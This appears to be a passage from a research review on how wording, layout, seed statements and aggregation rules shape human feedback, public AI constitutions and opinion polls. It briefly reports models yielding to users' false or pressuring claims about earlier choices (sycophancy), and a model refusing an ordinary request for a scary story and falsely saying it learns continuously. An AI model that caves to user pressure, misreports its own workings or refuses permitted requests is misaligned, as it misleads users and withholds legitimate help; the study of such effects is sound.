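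The researchers say it is unknown whether filtering gives a better trained model. But a developer who adopts the filter gets a stricter standard of harm from the same ratings, and could do so without intending to. The developer could not avoid this problem by recruiting raters more carefully, because raters' demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained little or none of their inconsistency.

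One objection is that none of this requires new categories, because statisticians can already model inconsistent ratings. The Bradley–Terry model can include a separate reliability for each rater, and more elaborate versions add effects for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that these tools exist, but reply that a single noise term cannot distinguish a score unrelated to values from one that is informative as long as the wording stays fixed, and that standard noise models handle errors in one direction badly.

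The objection is partly right, because a model could estimate and remove a wording effect if the data contained several wordings of the same item. But ordinary preference data contain one wording and one answer per rater, and a model cannot infer from a single score of 87 that the same person would have given 54 on another day. So the disagreement is largely about what data to collect. The researchers suggest that repeating a small subset of items would be enough to start with, which also answers the complaint that checking everything would cost too much.

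### Changing only the question

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked whether the people who write the questions could deliberately change raters' choices. The paper, since revised, starts from a problem in the training algorithm, which must assume how people's values lead to their choices in order to learn those values. If that assumption is wrong, the algorithm will infer the wrong values even from sincere answers.

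They studied short clips of a vehicle driving around a grid. Each move costs 1 point, driving over a coin gains 1, and reaching the goal gains 50. Raters see two clips and choose one. The most common assumption is that people compare *partial return*, the sum of the points collected during each clip. With G for that sum in place of the reward, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G(A) − G(B)))

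The alternative is that people compare *regret*, meaning how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best available ones. For a position *s* and a move *a*, let V\*(s) be the highest total still achievable from that position, and Q\*(s, a) the highest total achievable after making that move. The regret of a clip adds up the losses at each step:

regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(regret(B) − regret(A)))

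In this invented example, the two rules make opposite predictions. The goal is six moves away, so the best possible total is 50 − 6 = 44. In clip A, the vehicle spends three moves driving away from the goal and picks up two coins, for a partial return of −1. In clip B, it drives three moves straight towards the goal, for a partial return of −3. A's partial return is 2 points higher, so the partial-return rule predicts that 88% of people will choose A. But A leaves the vehicle nine moves from the goal. If there are no more coins on the way, its best total is now −1 + 50 − 9 = 40, a regret of 4. Clip B has a regret of 0, so the regret rule predicts that only 2% will choose A.

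If people chose B because it showed better driving, an algorithm that assumed partial return might infer that they dislike coins. Most RLHF algorithms assume partial return, but earlier work by some of the same researchers found that regret better fits people's unprompted choices. Where most researchers would change the algorithm, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people answer without changing what they value.

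Their first intervention displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it. People's choices moved towards whichever number they saw, though nobody had told them to use it. In real AI training nobody knows the correct points in advance, so this result mainly shows how suggestible raters are. The second intervention taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, which also worked within the same game. In a different game, the training in partial return still had an effect but the training in regret did not, perhaps because the calculation had tired them out.

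The third intervention changed only the question. One group saw the neutral version, "Which path do you prefer?" A second group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which was meant to encourage judgements by partial return, and a third saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was meant to encourage judgements by regret. The question about immediate outcomes produced a small but statistically significant shift in the intended direction, while the one about decision-making produced no significant shift. The rewards learned from each of these two questions led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the neutral question, though the researchers judged this by comparing curves rather than with a statistical test.

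In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers tried the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to where the vehicle would probably end up, which in this version differs from regret. The question did not have a significant intended effect, but it significantly shifted choices towards regret. Evidently, someone who words a question can change people's answers without being able to predict how.

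This is thin evidence that wording alone has an effect. Each group in the main question test had only nine people after the researchers excluded 33 of 60 participants for failing comprehension or attention checks. The researchers also ran several tests, so one p-value just below the usual threshold could be luck. The game differs from most chatbot training, where a rater judges a single reply and the two rules largely agree. The difference between the rules would matter more for AI agents that carry out long tasks, where a rater could reward either a good result or a sensible decision that turned out badly. These findings don't settle whether it is legitimate to steer raters in this way.

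### Screens and instructions

An older experiment on a simpler task provides firmer evidence. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), 917 Americans labelled tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither in late 2022. The researchers randomly assigned them to five groups that differed only in the layout of the task. All five groups read the same definitions and covered the same 3,000 tweets. The table shows the percentage of labels that marked each kind of content.

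| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6 | 26.8 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8 | 29.6 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5 | 28.2 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4 | 33.5 |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0 | 31.8 |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. It also requires the fewest clicks, and Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common layout in practice. In the last two rows, raters applied each label less often when it came second, after they had worked through up to 50 tweets. Tiredness would explain this drop and fits Krosnick's account of satisficing. An experiment the year before found a larger order effect, with hate speech labels falling from 46.6% to 39.3% of tweets when that question came second.

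The researchers then trained a separate set of language models on the labels from each layout. When they tested the models on labels from all five layouts combined, those trained on single-screen labels were the worst at detecting offensive language, with 77.2% accuracy compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the rest. The layout therefore had a modest effect on the models' accuracy. The models also disagreed with one another about individual tweets, which an overall accuracy score may not reveal. These were small classifiers, a generation older than the chatbots now trained with RLHF. The paper's more lasting contribution is to show, with random assignment and hundreds of raters, that the layout of a labeling task can change how much hate speech a dataset seems to contain.

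Written instructions can have a similar effect, and more detail does not always improve them. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a story about researchers who classified television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers worked hard to get their coders to agree and succeeded, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The labels were reliable but not valid, since few viewers would accept that grouping.

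Kraus and Kroll recommend strict rules for tasks with one right answer, such as counting the words in a document. For tasks that depend on people's own beliefs, such as identifying sexist or political language, they recommend looser instructions and treating the remaining disagreement as information. But a developer has to decide which kind of task it is before seeing the answers. If detailed guidelines define "harmful", the standard comes from whoever wrote the guidelines rather than from the raters.

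Even telling people what their ratings are for can change the ratings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed they were training an AI system overrode their own judgements to teach it the norms they wanted it to have. A developer might welcome that, since people may want an assistant to behave better than they do. But ratings may then measure different things depending on whether the raters know their purpose.

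### Scores, choices and the rules for combining them

Preference reversals much like those Lichtenstein and Slovic found with gambles also appear in AI feedback. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected judgements of the same responses in two formats. In one, people scored each response from 1 to 7. In the other, people saw two responses and chose one or called them equal. The researchers then checked whether people chose the response with the higher score.

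The two formats disagreed in about 60% of comparisons. For human raters, though, most of this came from ties. In 45% of 500 comparisons, one format produced a tie and the other a preference. In another 14%, the response with the higher score lost the direct comparison. Some of these reversals would occur even with a single format, because people disagree with each other. One person's choices matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time, with half credit when just one side had called a tie.

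The format still affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from the same language model. The training feedback came from GPT-3.5, an AI model, because human feedback would have cost too much. Human judges then compared the selected responses with those of a rival model. Without any selection, the language model won 33.9% of these comparisons. It won 39.2% with the reward model trained on scores and 45.1% with the one trained on choices. When the judges scored responses instead of comparing them directly, the improvements were 5 and 4.3 points respectively. Training on choices therefore had a clear advantage only when the judges also made choices. Bansal and colleagues describe each format as favouring its own kind of training, but a gap of 0.7 points is too small to show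 that scoring favours training on scores.

Later work has used larger tests with several models. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five AI responses to prompts related to gender on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, using a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". On average, about three people rated each response, and they gave differing ratings in 85% of cases.

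The researchers turned the toxicity ratings into several training sets and fine-tuned seven language models on each. They used *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the toxicity of the fine-tuned models' responses. The table shows how much the average toxicity score fell under five ways of handling disagreement.

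| Treatment of differing ratings | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average them | 0.229 |
| Take the majority | 0.158 |
| Take the first rater's answer | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The last row is weak support for this, because keeping only unanimous items discards about 85% of the data, and any model would learn less from what remains. Comparing averaging with taking the first rater's answer is fairer, because both leave one rating per item. Averaging, which uses every rater's answer, reduced toxicity more than 1.5 times as much.

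The researchers also compared rating scales. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the original five options, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. But every participant had used the five-point scale, and the researchers merged the options afterwards, dropping neutral answers for the two-option version. The experiment therefore measures what a developer loses by simplifying the data, but not how people would have answered a yes-or-no question. The split-ballot studies in the previous section suggest that they might have divided differently.

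These effects can be larger than the effect of who did the rating. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than models trained on men's by 0.035, while the choice between majority voting and keeping every rating made a difference of 0.084. A developer could recruit a carefully balanced panel, then change one line of code and affect toxicity more than the choice of raters did. However, a less toxic model doesn't necessarily reflect its raters' views better. If most raters found a response acceptable, a model that learned to avoid it would score well on toxicity while departing from the majority's view.

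### Would a developer notice?

Developers sometimes ask raters to explain their choices as a check on quality. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how reliable these explanations are. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and had to justify some of their choices. Four times per person, the screen presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants pointed out the switch in only 9% of the 200 cases.

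One participant chose a reply that connected the name "morning star" with the planet Venus. The screen then presented the other reply, which described Lucifer as a planet, as the participant's choice, and the participant praised its specific and accurate information. Psychologists call this failure to notice a swapped choice *choice blindness*, and earlier experiments had found it with photographs of faces and with moral opinions.

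The switch came after the choice, so the experiment does not show that the original choices were wrong. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the switch, and nine described it afterwards but had not objected at the time, perhaps because they assumed the website had a fault. But the result does undermine the use of a fluent explanation as proof that a recorded preference is the rater's own.

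AI raters can also be swayed by the order of the responses and by what users tell them. Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about every pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its choice changed with the order. Ties made up 47% of its comparisons, compared with 31% for people. Wu told fifteen newer models, all from 2025 or earlier, that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected this false claim, but one of the nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted it 52% of the time when its earlier answer gave a choice without reasons. When a user correctly recalled the choice but said the other response was much better, the typical model gave way in 91% of cases.

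A larger sample cannot remove an influence that raters share, as the example of "forbid" and "allow" showed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could be one such influence. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but contains no data from raters. Suppose rested raters choose a comforting reply over a blunt one half the time, and strained raters choose it 70% of the time. If strained raters supply 40% of the data, the comforting reply wins 58% of comparisons instead of 50%.

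Developers usually test a reward model by counting how often it predicts human comparisons held back from training, but this test would probably not reveal the problem. Wu trained reward models on a public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons after reversing some of the labels. With 10% reversed, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Yet later training relies on the gap between the rewards for preferred and rejected responses, and the average gap halved for a small model when 16% of labels were wrong and for a larger one when 33% were wrong.

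The effect depended heavily on which labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the clearest winners left most of the signal intact, while reversing the 30% that were closest nearly destroyed it. Close calls are also where a change of wording seems most likely to change the answer. Wu could also test against the original labels, which a developer does not have. If a slanted question produced both the training and test data, a reward model that has learned the slant will predict the test answers better than one that has not.

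## How do design choices shape the rules that the public writes for an AI model?

Ratings shape a model indirectly, because an algorithm has to infer a standard from thousands of separate choices. Some developers have instead asked the public to propose or judge rules in plain words. The people running the process can still influence the result, though they seem to have less room to do so, because they decide how the question begins, which examples participants read, how much agreement a rule needs and how to word the final text.

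### Finishing a sentence

In its 2023 exercise for OpenAI, the Collective Intelligence Project asked people to vote on endings to a sentence that began "When it comes to making AI safe for the public". Each ending named something the participant wanted to ensure. On a voting website called All Our Ideas, people saw two endings at a time and chose one. They could also add their own.

However people finish it, the sentence takes for granted that AI needs to be made safe, which is called a *presupposition*. Someone who thinks AI is already safe enough, or whose main worry is that rules will delay useful products, has no natural way to finish the sentence. Endings about oversight, understanding and governance ranked highest, and concerns about overbearing regulation ranked lowest. The order might have been different if the sentence had begun "When it comes to getting the benefits of AI to the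 public". The ranking also shows only that people preferred some endings on the list to others, which is a weaker claim than the headline finding that they want regulation.

Participants, rather than the organisers, wrote the five top-ranked endings in the Collective Intelligence Project's exercise, according to a later account. They had written only 44 of the 136 endings in the final pool. If authorship made no difference to the ranking, participants would take all of the top five places about 0.3% of the time. Participants changed the list of endings, but every ending they wrote had to follow the same opening words.

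### Who took part, and what they read first

Later in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to write a *constitution*, a list of principles for training a language model. In Anthropic's method, the model produces pairs of responses, and an AI model chooses between them according to the principles. The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same.

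The 1,002 participants matched US adults on age, gender, income and region, but they were also screened for interest in AI. They were asked which of several topics they had discussed with friends or family in the past month, and which they had read news articles about in the past four months. The researchers invited only people who chose generative AI both times, because pilots without this screen had attracted more junk submissions. *Collective Constitutional AI* argues that the screen should not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having read about AI and discussed it. The screen limited the "public" to people who were already following AI, and matching on age or income cannot correct for that.

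Participants could agree, disagree or pass on proposed rules in a modified version of Polis, an online tool for collecting opinions. The instructions described the rules as coming from "people like you", which was untrue for the first participants, because the researchers had written all 21 statements they saw. These *seed statements* showed people what a suitable rule might look like. Participants could add a rule only after casting 30 votes, or after voting on every available statement if there were fewer than 30. The first people to write a rule had therefore just read 21 examples from the researchers. If people answer from whatever is in mind at the time, as Zaller argued, showing them examples first is a strong way to influence what they write.

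### Did the seeds matter?

Seven of the seed statements drew directly on Anthropic's constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* argues that the seeds probably made no material difference, because 275 statements remained after moderation and only the earliest voters were especially likely to see the seeds.

A rough check of the published lists shows that nine of the 21 seeds (43%) reappear almost word for word among the public's 75 final rules, either alone or merged with similar statements. The median score was just below the cut-off, so somewhat fewer than half of all statements passed. Since the two rates are similar, voters do not seem to have favoured the seeds, which supports the argument on this point.

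However, five of Anthropic's seven seeds reappear, compared with four of the other 14. When choosing the seeds, the researchers had labelled eight as potentially controversial, and none of those reappears. Nine of the other 13 do, including all five of Anthropic's. Someone who knows that the aggregation rule rewards consensus can apparently predict which statements are likely to reappear.

For five of the nine surviving seeds, the list of merged statements also contains a similar statement. For example, "Everyone should be treated equally well" appears beside the seed on universal equality. Those ideas might have reached the constitution without the seeds, but the seeds could also have prompted the similar statements. The other four seeds have no similar statement in the list. They concern threatening behaviour, human rights, torture and slavery, and giving information without being confident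 of it, and all but the last came from Anthropic. One Anthropic principle, "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive", went to the public as a seed and became a public rule with identical wording. The researchers estimate that the two constitutions share about half their concepts, and some of that overlap comes from seeds that Anthropic wrote.

A seed statement can affect how the public appears even if it fails to win consensus. The study gives two examples of conflicting public statements that failed. One puts the common good above individual rights, and the other puts individual liberty above collective welfare. Both were seeds, so the researchers wrote both sides of this disagreement.

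The seeds had a modest direct effect, accounting for nine of the 75 rules. Their indirect effect, through what people then wrote, is harder to judge. In pilots without seeds, participants were often confused and proposed out-of-scope statements, so the seeds evidently changed what people wrote, as the researchers intended. A split-ballot experiment with different sets of seeds could measure how much, but the main study used only one set.

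### How a statement qualified

Participants contributed 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept about a quarter after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and statements they considered irrelevant. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because changing a constitution cannot give a model the means to report anything. That is true, but the statement also expresses a view about how AI should behave, and removing it left no record of how many people shared that view.

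Polis then sorted the participants by their votes. It placed people who voted alike close together on a two-dimensional map and divided the map into clusters, which produced two opinion groups. Each statement received a *group-aware consensus* score. For a statement *s*, this is the product, over all groups *g*, of the estimated probability that a member of the group agrees:

GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s)

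The multiplication protects minorities. If 95% of one group and 20% of the other agree with a statement, it scores only 0.19, however large the first group is. A pass counts the same as a disagreement, because the formula includes only the probability of agreeing.

The effective cut-off was 0.723. A statement with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.720 and fails. If slightly different wording raises agreement in the second group to 81%, the score is 0.729 and the statement becomes a rule.

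There are far too few votes to detect such a difference. The 38,252 votes average at most 139 per surviving statement. The researchers report groups of 708 and 386 people (together slightly more than their 1,002 participants), so about 49 of those 139 votes would come from the smaller group. One person's vote there changes the group's agreement by two percentage points, twice the change in the example. With that many votes, chance typically moves a score near the cut-off by about 0.06. Since half of all statements scored above 0.70, many near the cut-off must have passed or failed by chance.

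The score also depends on the number of groups. If 90% of people in every group agree with a statement, it scores 0.81 with two groups, 0.729 with three and 0.656 with four. At the same cut-off, it would pass with three groups and fail with four, although nobody has changed their vote. Splitting a group in two can never raise the score, because the original group's agreement rate is an average of the two new rates, and an average of two proportions is never lower than their product.

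Splitting a group can change the order of statements as well as lower their scores, so a question-setter can't always correct for it by lowering the cut-off. Suppose 95% of group A and 76% of group B support one statement, while 85% and 86% support another. The first scores 0.722 and the second 0.731. If group A is divided into two halves with the same agreement rates, the first statement scores 0.686 and the second only 0.621, because group A's agreement rate is now multiplied in twice. Kenneth Arrow and other social choice theorists studied related problems in general form, but the practical cause here is a setting in clustering software.

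The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, which put the cutoff score at 0.723. Keeping the two constitutions similar in length made the training more likely to work and the two models easier to compare. It also meant that the length of Anthropic's document determined how much of the public's opinion became rules.

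If agreement is equal in both groups, a statement needs about 85% in each to pass. Broad statements can reach that more easily than specific ones. Asking people whether they agree also helps broad statements, because some people agree with whatever statement they are given. The final rules include instructions to choose the response with "the most good qualities" and the one that is "most worthwhile". The researchers see the low polarisation as a sign of common ground, but acknowledge that people may agree on a high-level principle and disagree about how to apply it.

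### From a vote to an instruction

The researchers next merged similar statements so that repetition would not give an idea extra weight. Three of them did this independently and settled their differences by discussion. But each theme's share of the constitution still depends on how many rules they made from its statements. For example, they merged ten statements about objectivity into four rules, and nine about keeping humans in charge into five.

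Merging the statements removed some of their content. One participant wanted the AI to provide balanced information reflecting "both sides of the political spectrum", and another wanted all sides of "a question or political disagreement". The merged version refers to all sides of "a situation" and doesn't mention politics. Another statement, that the AI should "not try to inject its opinion", directly answers whether an assistant should state political views. After merging, it became a rule that the AI should stick with facts over opinion. An assistant could follow that rule and still offer an opinion, provided it put the facts first.

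Finally, the researchers put each statement into the form "Choose the response that...", because training requires a choice between two responses. They tried to change as little as possible, but the new wording sometimes changed the standard that the statement set.

| What people voted on, or its merged version | Rule used in training |
|---|---|
| The AI should never sexually harass users | Least likely to be "viewed as sexual harassment by users" |
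| The AI should never provide misinformation | "least intended to provide misinformation" |
| The AI should never control, rule or lead humans | "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans" |

The first rule now depends on how users perceive a response. The second now depends on intention, so an honest mistake might satisfy it. In all three rules, "never" has become "least", so when both responses break the original rule, the AI model still chooses one, and training rewards that response.

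The two trained models differed only in their constitutions, so we can trace the effects of wording further than in most studies. When asked for a very scary story about death, the model with Anthropic's constitution wrote one, but the model with the public's constitution refused. The researchers connect the refusal to the rule "Choose the response that is least scary". People who wanted AI not to be scary may have been thinking of threats from machines rather than scary stories. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model answered that it learned continuously, in line with a rule about learning from mistakes. The other model correctly answered that its responses did not change with new information.

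The public's model showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two did equally well in mathematics and language. On survey questions about politics, the public's model more often declined to give an opinion, probably because of the rules on impartiality. Most participants may have wanted this, but the researchers did not ask them whether declining to answer was a good way to achieve the balance and objectivity they had voted for.

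### Judging answers written by a machine

OpenAI's 2025 study avoided this gap between principle and behaviour by asking people to rank actual responses, so its results depended more on the choice of prompts and responses. The prompts covered twelve parts of the Model Spec where OpenAI thought people might reasonably disagree, including the sections on objectivity, erotica and the targeted manipulation of political views. Participants therefore could not object to a rule that OpenAI considered settled.

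In the data OpenAI published on Hugging Face, participants said in 41% of the 18,384 assessments that they were "not at all likely" to ask a chatbot a question like the one they were judging. Some of these rankings may be non-attitudes, although people can have firm views on questions they would never ask.

One prompt in the data asks whether illegal immigrants are taking jobs from citizens. Three of the four responses say no, on cosmopolitan, libertarian and socialist grounds. The fourth calls the debate nuanced and summarises both sides. No response says yes, so someone who believes they do take jobs cannot rank their own opinion first, and their ranking may look like support for neutrality.

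Another prompt asks whether people should stop eating beef. One response weighs environmental, health and cultural factors. The others argue firmly for personal freedom, for preserving culinary heritage, or that people should "definitively" stop. Several participants objected to the last response as preachy or as giving orders, so their rankings do not show whether they would mind an assistant that gave its own view tentatively, with reasons. Neither prompt includes that option, though it is probably the most important one for deciding whether assistants should state political views.

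The choice of responses also affects the headline finding that participants agreed about 80% of the time with a model applying the Spec. Suppose a participant and the model both rank a balanced response first and order the other three at random. Four responses make six pairs, and the two rankings would agree on all three pairs that include the balanced response and, on average, on half of the other three. If OpenAI counted agreement by pairs, that alone would produce 75% agreement. The company also notes that its ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than the Spec's text.

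Participants ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once by their own preference and once by what would be best for the world. In the beef example, the response telling people to stop came last in one participant's personal ranking but second in their ranking for the world. OpenAI could have used either ranking to represent this person. Participants also had to mark any responses they found unacceptable before they ranked any. This may have made them more alert to harm while ranking, but everyone followed the same order, so the data can't be used to test this.

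### Six criteria to start with

After the rankings, participants saw six pre-written criteria for each prompt. On the scale from −10 to 10, a negative number meant that a response should avoid the behaviour. Participants had already taken a quiz that taught them to make criteria objective and specific to the prompt, and to recognise when a trivial matter had too large a weight. The quiz probably made the criteria easier to use, but it also taught people how strongly they should feel about some things. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the pre-written criteria may have anchored people's answers or missed concerns that mattered to them.

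Only the author of a new criterion rated it, whereas many people could rate the pre-written ones. This affects the scores calculated from the full record, because the researchers multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of its number of raters. A criterion with 16 raters therefore counts twice as much as one with the same average and a single rater. The typical prompt had about 15 criteria. If six were pre-written with 16 raters each, and all the criteria had equally strong average ratings, those six would supply 56% of the total weight.

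The distilled version may instead favour criteria that participants wrote themselves. It prioritises criteria with the highest average ratings, and someone who writes a criterion will probably rate it highly. A pre-written criterion needs high ratings from many people to reach the same average.

To make the distilled version, the researchers also rewrote every criterion so that its weight was positive. This is harmless when the behaviour has a clear opposite. For example, participants gave a negative rating to a criterion in the full record that describes a response hinting that poorer people are lazy, and it became an instruction not to imply this. But a negative rating for "take a clear, one-sided stance" could mean that the assistant should take a qualified stance, present both sides equally or say nothing. Rugg's experiment on "forbid" and "allow" also suggests that people who reject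 one statement do not necessarily accept its opposite. The description on Hugging Face warns that merging, negating and selecting criteria can make the distilled version drift from the data.

The published examples show signs of drift. In one, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without being sued. In the full record, participants wanted the response to avoid endorsing or repeating sexist stereotypes, but the distilled version says it should challenge them, which is a stronger requirement. In another, a parent wants to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. Under one distilled criterion, the response should avoid expressing personal opinions, while under another it should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. The researchers intended the distilled criteria to be compatible, yet this pair closely resembles "be neutral and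 take a position on one side", which they gave as an example of a contradiction they removed from the data.

### Testing the criteria

Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on new responses to 140 of the prompts. They had a language model rewrite the crowd's favourite response to each prompt in two ways, once to satisfy more of the criteria and once only to make it clearer and more helpful. Then 982 people ranked the original and the two rewrites. Of these, 685 had taken part in the first study and 297 were newcomers from 31 countries.

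The response with the higher score on the criteria won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, with similar results for both groups of raters. Scores based on the full record matched the crowd's average ranking for 75% of pairs, and those based on the distilled version matched it for 76%. Averages are easier to predict because individual disagreements partly cancel out. Guessing would give 50% on either measure.

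The criteria therefore contain information about what people prefer, including people who had no part in writing them. But the test used prompts from the same set, so it cannot show whether those prompts gave a slanted picture of what the public wants. It also cannot show whether different pre-written criteria would have predicted the rankings equally well.

The scores put only 61% of pairs of original responses in the right order with the full record, and 58% with the distilled version. This is surprising, because participants had written criteria with those responses fresh in their minds. The researchers say the two results are hard to compare, since the original responses had a wider range of scores. Yet they found that larger differences in score make preferences easier to predict, so the wider range should have helped. Perhaps the later test was easier because it included a response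 rewritten to meet the criteria. If the rewriting also made that response more thorough, people may have liked it for that reason. A direct comparison between the two rewrites would help settle this, but the headline figures combine all the pairs.

### What OpenAI changed and what it declined

OpenAI used two methods to turn the rankings into proposed changes. In one, an AI model searched for patterns of disagreement, suggested new text and kept the suggestions that made the ranking model agree more closely with participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally.

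OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's announcement, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted and presented as a clarification. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new rule keeps this exception and allows political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, politician or party.

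OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals that many participants supported. It rejected allowing political content tailored to particular audiences because of the risk of individualised targeting on a large scale, so the adopted wording specifies a broad audience. It agreed in principle to allow erotica for consenting adults but postponed this until it had better safeguards.

There is a good argument for rejecting tailored political content. A participant who reads one persuasive message for one audience has no reason to think about millions of them. OpenAI itself says that the study recorded individual preferences on specific prompts without necessarily considering wider social effects. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also commits the company to preventing the use of its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. But this weakness affects all the study's results, including those that support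 the existing rules. If OpenAI cites it only when participants want something the company opposes, the public can confirm a rule more easily than change it.

OpenAI is open about making the final decision itself. It said in 2025 that it was less likely to adopt changes to its highest-level rules, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a broad group of OpenAI staff approves each update. The company did not show participants its final proposals, so it does not know whether the people who ranked the political responses would have supported the resulting sentence.

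## What do opinion polls, AI-run interviews and simulated respondents record?

Few people will ever rank an AI model's responses or propose a rule for one. Opinion polls reach far more of the public, and companies and politicians quote them as evidence of what people want from AI. Most readers see only one or two percentages from a poll, so its influence depends on both the questions and how the pollster turns the answers into a headline.

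### Hopes and fears in one survey

For the Anthropic Public Record, the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Anthropic (2026) published the results in June. The most common hope was curing diseases, at 48%, and the most common fear was job loss, at 64%. These percentages don't show whether fear outweighs hope, because people answered the two questions in different ways. They picked their top three hopes from a list of 17. For fears, they flagged which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale.

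People could pick only three of the 17 hopes, so the hopes could average at most about 18%, but they could pick any number of fears. Job loss, dependence on AI for thinking, and misinformation worried 64%, 56% and 52% of people, and every other harm worried at least a quarter. These figures add up to an average of roughly six or more harms per person. The 48% leaves out someone who badly wants a cure for cancer but wants three other things slightly more, while the 64% includes someone who is slightly worried about jobs. Anthropic itself says that the figures for hopes and fears are not comparable.

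Comparing hope with fear requires a question that puts both on the same scale. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the answers to one such question from October, when 40% of Americans were more anxious than hopeful about AI, 27% were more hopeful and 26% were equally both. More Americans may therefore be fearful than hopeful, though the 48% and 64% don't support that conclusion.

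The 64% also depends on a cut-off. Anthropic counted everyone who chose 2 ("somewhat worried") or higher, so four of the five ratings counted as worry. The published results don't show how many people chose each rating. Every number in the table below except the 64 is invented to show how a stricter cut-off could change the result.

| Ratings counted as worried | Job loss | AI escaping human control |
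|---|---|---|
| 2 or higher | 64 | 40 |
| 3 or higher | 38 | 34 |
| 4 or higher | 18 | 28 |

A stricter cut-off always gives a smaller headline figure, and here it also changes which fear ranks first. Anthropic counted everyone who had any worry about each risk and concluded that Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI "going rogue". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the same order when it asked people to choose, with 52% more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents.

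The survey's finding on government depends on a similar cut-off. In total, 71% of people said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI. But when they were asked how heavily it should be involved in each of eight areas, a majority favored more than a minimal role only in privacy (56%) and child safety (52%).

### Five ways to ask about regulation

At least five pollsters, including Navigator and Quinnipiac, asked Americans about regulating AI in September and October 2026. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) presents a University of Southern California (USC) survey of 2,980 people. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gives the results of a survey of 1,074 likely voters, and MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) covers a Harris poll for a Harvard research centre. The announcements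 and press reports paraphrase the questions, so the table does too.

| Poll | Question, as paraphrased | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| USC, from Agsten and Bruine de Bruin | Is the government doing too little to regulate AI? | 76% say too little |
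| Harris, from MediaPost | Should a bipartisan government agency regulate AI? | 74% want this |
| Navigator Research | Should there be more or less regulation of AI? | 66% more, 12% less |
| Rasmussen Reports | Does the government need to regulate AI, or to stay out of the way and let the free market decide? | 64% regulate, 26% stay out |

A clear majority supported regulation in every version, including those that offered an explicit alternative. This is better evidence than the Collective Intelligence Project's 2023 exercise, in which people completed a sentence that already assumed AI needed to be made safe. A politician can reasonably say that most Americans want more regulation of AI than they have now.

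The size of the majority is much less certain. In the USC poll, 76% said the government does too little to regulate AI, but only 64% told Rasmussen that it needs to regulate AI, although anyone who holds the first view should also hold the second. Likely voters may differ from Americans in general, and 10% of Rasmussen's respondents were unsure. The phrase "free market" may also have given people a familiar reason to oppose regulation, much as "freedom" gave some people a reason to allow speeches against religion. Only a split-ballot experiment could separate these explanations.

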